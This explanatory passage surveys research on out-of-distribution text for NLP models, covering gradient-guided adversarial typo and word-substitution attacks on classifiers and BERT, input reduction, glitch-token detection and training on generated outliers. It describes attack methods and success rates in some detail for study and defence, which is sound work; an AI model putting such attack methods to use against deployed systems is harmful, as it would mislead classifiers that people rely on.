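The estimate ranks the first three words correctly but ranks "wonderful" highest, because it assumes that entropy keeps rising at the same rate. Entropy actually peaks when the total is zero and then falls. The classifier gives the sentence with "wonderful" the same probability of being positive as it gave the original of being negative. A careful search therefore runs the model on several top candidates before accepting one. Here it would choose "The waiter was slow and the food was unhurried".

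The gradient saves a great deal of computation. Suppose a beam search makes eight changes to a 200-character text, keeps ten versions at each step and can use 70 characters. It needs about 80 forward and 80 backward passes with the gradient, and about 1.1 million forward passes without it.

### Why the allowed set matters

An unrestricted search for high perplexity is pointless because it would find random gibberish, which teaches us nothing about the model. If a tokenizer has 50,000 tokens, strings of tokens drawn uniformly at random have a perplexity of at least 50,000 on (geometric) average under any language model. The misspelled web pages in Ruan and colleagues' experiment had perplexities of around 40. A search for low perplexity would find repetitive gibberish, because repetition makes text highly probable, as *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* found. A search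 for low confidence may find nothing strange. For example, the simple classifier gives "The waiter walked to the table" a 50% chance of being positive because the sentence expresses no opinion.

A useful search needs a rule that keeps the text natural, and the choice of rule largely determines what the search finds. Ebrahimi and colleagues first attacked a classifier that reads news items letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. They changed at most 10% of the characters and required each changed word to become a non-word, so that its meaning was less likely to change. Under these rules, beam search made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the items. The changes barely affected people, whose median accuracy was 85.7% on altered items and 87.5% on clean ones. The misspellings were unfamiliar only to the classifier, which gave "loral",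 a misspelling of "local", an internal vector closer to those of "moral" and "coral" than to that of "local".

Ebrahimi and colleagues used stricter rules for a film-review classifier that reads whole words. A replacement word had to be the same part of speech as the original and have a similar vector, and the search could not change common function words. It found only 41 successful examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right.

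The attacks in Nguyen and Luu's experiment had looser limits. They could replace a word with any of 50 candidates, as long as a separate model scored the new text at least 0.84 similar to the original. Within those limits, BERT-Attack made BERT misclassify almost every film review. The limits require the new text to resemble the original, but they don't require it to be something a person might have written.

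Typos found by gradient-guided search may also be more useful for training than random ones. The news classifier misclassified 8.27% of clean items after ordinary training, 7.65% after training with searched typos and 8.60% after training with random ones. The improvement over ordinary training is about 47 of the 7,600 test items, so it could be due to chance. Searched typos gave clearer protection against attacks, with beam search succeeding on 69% of items, compared with 96% after training with random typos and 98% after ordinary training.

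### Nonsense that a model treats as familiar

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by staying confident on meaningless text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) looked for such text using input reduction, which repeatedly removes the word whose loss would lower the model's confidence least and stops when any further removal would change the prediction. Unlike Parallel Local Search, which fixes the number of words in advance, input reduction looks for the shortest text that keeps the prediction. To find shorter texts, Feng and colleagues added a beam search that considers up to five words for removal at each step.

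"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" tested three models from 2017, which answered questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), judged whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and answered questions about pictures (VQA). It shortened only the question, or the second sentence in SNLI, and left the paragraph, first sentence or picture intact. On average, 2.3 words remained in SQuAD, 1.5 in SNLI and 2.3 in VQA. One SQuAD question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When it was reduced to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%.

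The process can go wrong at the first step. One question was about where the Broncos had practised for the Super Bowl, and "Broncos" was the least important word by the model's own measure. Without that word, a reader could not tell which of the two teams in the paragraph the question was about, but the model's confidence stayed high.

For each task, Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. The table shows the people's accuracy, or F1 for SQuAD. The last column is for texts shortened in the same way after the retraining described below.

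| Task | Full text | Reduced text | Reduced text, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

People also compared the reduced texts with texts of the same length made by removing random words, and showed little preference for either.

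Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because ordinary training never rewards a model for being unsure. They rule out overfitting late in training as the main cause, because versions of the SQuAD model saved after earlier passes behaved similarly. The datasets may also contribute. A model with a different design made the same prediction on 81.3% of 150 reduced SNLI texts, which would be unlikely if the predictions came from an accident of one model's initial weights. Both models may have learned real patterns in SNLI, where the second sentence alone often reveals the answer.

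To make the models less confident on such fragments, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned them to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃)).

The first sum rewards correct answers on ordinary examples x, and the second rewards high entropy H on reduced examples x̃. Accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed, rising 0.6 points on SQuAD and staying within 0.1 on the other tasks. The method now left more words, averaging 5.0 in SQuAD, 2.2 in SNLI and 2.9 in VQA. The question about Tesla shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", and the model's confidence fell to 52%. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts of the same lengths produced neither effect, so the search was needed to find fragments worth training on.

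### Under-trained tokens

Single tokens are easier to search than sentences, because a vocabulary has at most a few hundred thousand tokens and a program can check them all. Some tokens almost never appear in the model's training data, because developers usually build the tokenizer separately, often from different text. These tokens can make a model produce unrelated or garbled output, so researchers call them glitch tokens. One example is " SolidGoldMagikarp" in the GPT-2 tokenizer.

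*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) looks for signs of missing training in the model's weights. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. A token that never occurs in the input gets no other updates to its input vector, so the vector shrinks towards zero. If each step removes 0.001% of its length, less than 1% is left after 500,000 steps. For most models, the paper therefore uses the length of a token's input vector to indicate missing training.

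Some models use the same vectors for input and output, and for these the length is less informative. Training pushes the output vectors of all unused tokens in a similar direction, because none of them is ever the correct next token. Land and Bartolo therefore average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and call the result u. The indicator for a token with vector E is its cosine distance from u,

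1 − (E · u) / (‖E‖ ‖u‖),

and a small distance suggests an under-trained token.

They then test the 2% of tokens that look most suspicious. They prompt the model in several ways to repeat each token, and count the token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt. On OLMo 7B, whose training data is public, the indicators closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training. Testing the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, and 175 of them were among the most suspicious 2%.

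| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 639 | 32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,968 | 2,047 |

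A mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's explains much of the variation between models. GPT-NeoX's developers used the same dataset for both, and only ten tokens failed the test. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer with different training data and has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. But the two Gemma models share a tokenizer, and the smaller one has almost four times as many confirmed tokens as the larger. The test probably also measures how well a model can repeat unusual strings in general.

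Later methods changed the indicator. *GlitchProber* (2024) trains a classifier to recognise the unusual internal activations that glitch tokens cause. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that leave the model uncertain when it tries to repeat them:

1. Start with one token and compute the entropy of the model's prediction.
2. Take the 32 untested tokens with the most similar vectors and estimate their entropies from the gradient.
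3. Run the model on the eight with the highest estimates, and flag a token if the model fails to repeat it under three different prompts.
4. Continue from whichever of the eight has the highest actual entropy.

Staying close to the current token avoids the error that made "wonderful" look promising, and larger neighbourhoods generally gave worse results. Across ten models, the first 2,000 tokens that Wu and colleagues' method chose included 980 glitch tokens on average, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's indicators. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, Land and Bartolo's indicators found more glitch tokens (1,893 compared with 1,839).

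*From Where Words Come* (2026) examined three code models. In StarCoder2, 44% of the under-trained tokens were variable names or parts of them, which the paper attributes to large code repositories dominating the tokenizer's data. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) added Estonian tokens to a Llama 3.2 model and found that continuing the tokenizer's original training left fewer under-trained tokens than taking new ones from a separately trained tokenizer. *MUTANT* (2025) reports far fewer under-trained tokens when the last tenth of the vocabulary consists of multi-word tokens instead of more word fragments.

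*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole vocabulary of ten models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. Each model had to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters, and a token counted as a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks. By this definition, 11.9% to 19.5% of each vocabulary consists of glitch tokens. On repetition alone, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 11,733 tokens, while Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Land and Bartolo tested only the most suspicious tokens and counted one only if the model gave it a probability below 1%, whereas *GlitchPatch* counts any inexact repetition. Most tokens on the longer list are therefore not necessarily rare in the training data.

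Tang and colleagues' remedy replaces a glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string. One model described a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", an icon library, but answered correctly when the name had a space in the middle. Their program tries several ways of splitting each token and keeps the one that works best. On average, 85% of glitch tokens then passed all three tasks on prompts that weren't used to choose the split. Since the letters stay the same, the problem must come from the token rather than the string. Newer models have the problem too, according to user reports that Tang and colleagues cite about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

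### Training on generated outliers

Once developers have examples of OOD text, they can train a model to recognise it. In outlier exposure, they add real text from unrelated datasets and train the model to spread its probability evenly over all the labels when it sees that text. Real outliers take effort to collect and may be too easy to recognise, so some researchers generate their own, called pseudo-OOD text.

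*OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) generates out-of-distribution sentences for assistants that sort requests by purpose, such as asking for a fare or a flight. HotFlip tries to change a model's answer while preserving the sentence's meaning, and OutFlip reverses this by trying to keep the answer while changing the meaning. It replaces the word that matters most to the prediction with one of unrelated meaning, chosen from the 1% of the vocabulary that should raise the loss least, according to the gradient. If the classifier still gives the old answer, the new sentence joins the training set under the label "unknown". The process then repeats with the retrained classifier.

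Choi and colleagues hid some types of request during training and measured how well classifiers handled both known and hidden types. On Snips, with a quarter of the types known, a convolutional network that rejected low-confidence requests had an F1 score of 34.2. OutFlip raised it to 79.2, and the best competing method reached 69.5. With three quarters of the types known, OutFlip scored 89.0 and the best competitor 88.3. On a Korean dataset with three quarters known, OutFlip scored 86.9, while simply rejecting low-confidence requests scored 89.6. With a quarter of the types known on Snips, the generated sentences also raised the score of a different model, BERT, from 34.7 to 74.5.

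Choi and colleagues checked 200 generated sentences by hand and found that 186 were outside the known types. In one of the failures, the program changed "fare" to "airplane" in a request for the cheapest round trip. This turned a question about fares into a valid question about flights, but the program still labelled it "unknown". The method doesn't require fluent sentences, so a classifier may learn to reject odd wording instead of unfamiliar requests.

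Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *NoiER*, do without a search. Their program deletes words, shuffles them or replaces them with random ones, and the model learns to be uncertain about the result. The training loss is

loss(f(x), y) + JSD(f(x̃), u),

where x̃ is the noised sentence, u gives every label the same probability, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each of three datasets and used its confidence to detect text from the others. The table gives AUROC, where 50 is guessing.

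| Training text | OOD text | Ordinary training | All three kinds of noise | Best kind of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines, by topic | Tweets about COVID-19 | 77.0 | 82.1 | 92.9 |
| Headlines, real or fake | Tweets about COVID-19 | 59.9 | 76.6 | 80.2 |
| Tweets about COVID-19 | Both kinds of headline | 41.6 | 88.9 | 92.6 |

The ordinary model trained on tweets was more confident about headlines than about tweets. Noise training corrected this, and F1 on ordinary text fell by only 0.6 to 1.4 points. Adding Gaussian noise to the sentence's vector instead did not help.

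These tests may be easier than they look, because the tweets average 42 tokens and the headlines between 10 and 17, so length alone could identify the source. The best noise for the model trained on tweets was deleting 40% of the words, which also shortens the texts, so that model may partly have learned to make less confident predictions on any short text. Random replacement worked best for the two headline datasets, where deletion would make short texts even shorter.

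### When to train for the same answer and when for uncertainty

Wei and Zou also deleted, swapped and replaced words, but they kept the original label. Consistency regularisation similarly penalises a model for changing its prediction when a sentence is noised. NoiER penalises any confident prediction on a noised sentence, so the two methods can train a model to respond to the same text in opposite ways.

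The suitable target depends on what the noise leaves intact:

| Altered version of "The food was terrible" | What a reader can tell | Suitable target |
|---|---|---|
| The food was terribel | The review is negative | The same prediction |
| was food the | Nothing about the verdict | High uncertainty |
| The food was not terrible | The verdict has changed | A new label |

By this standard, NoiER often trains the model to be too uncertain. Its best setting for the topic dataset replaced about one word in ten, or roughly one word per headline. Most such headlines still have an obvious topic, but the model learns to give all four topics equal probability. It stays accurate on clean headlines because it can detect when a word has been randomly replaced. It may also be unsure about a headline with a typo or an unfamiliar name, but Jang and Lukasiewicz did not test it on headlines with human errors.

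An even split is also not the best guess when some labels are more common than others, so it then makes sense only as a signal that the system should not answer. Not answering can suit a booking assistant, which can ask the user to rephrase. A translation system has to produce a translation for every misspelled sentence, so consistency is the better choice for mild noise.

Developers can use both targets in one model, training it for consistency on lightly damaged text and for uncertainty on heavily damaged text. To decide which damage counts as heavy, they can ask people to label a sample of the damaged text. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, people's scores on SQuAD fell from 81 to 32 when the questions were reduced, which supports training for uncertainty. On contradictions in SNLI, people still chose the right label for 61% of the reduced texts, compared with 76% of the full ones, so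 training for complete uncertainty on those texts would teach the model to ignore evidence that people can still use.
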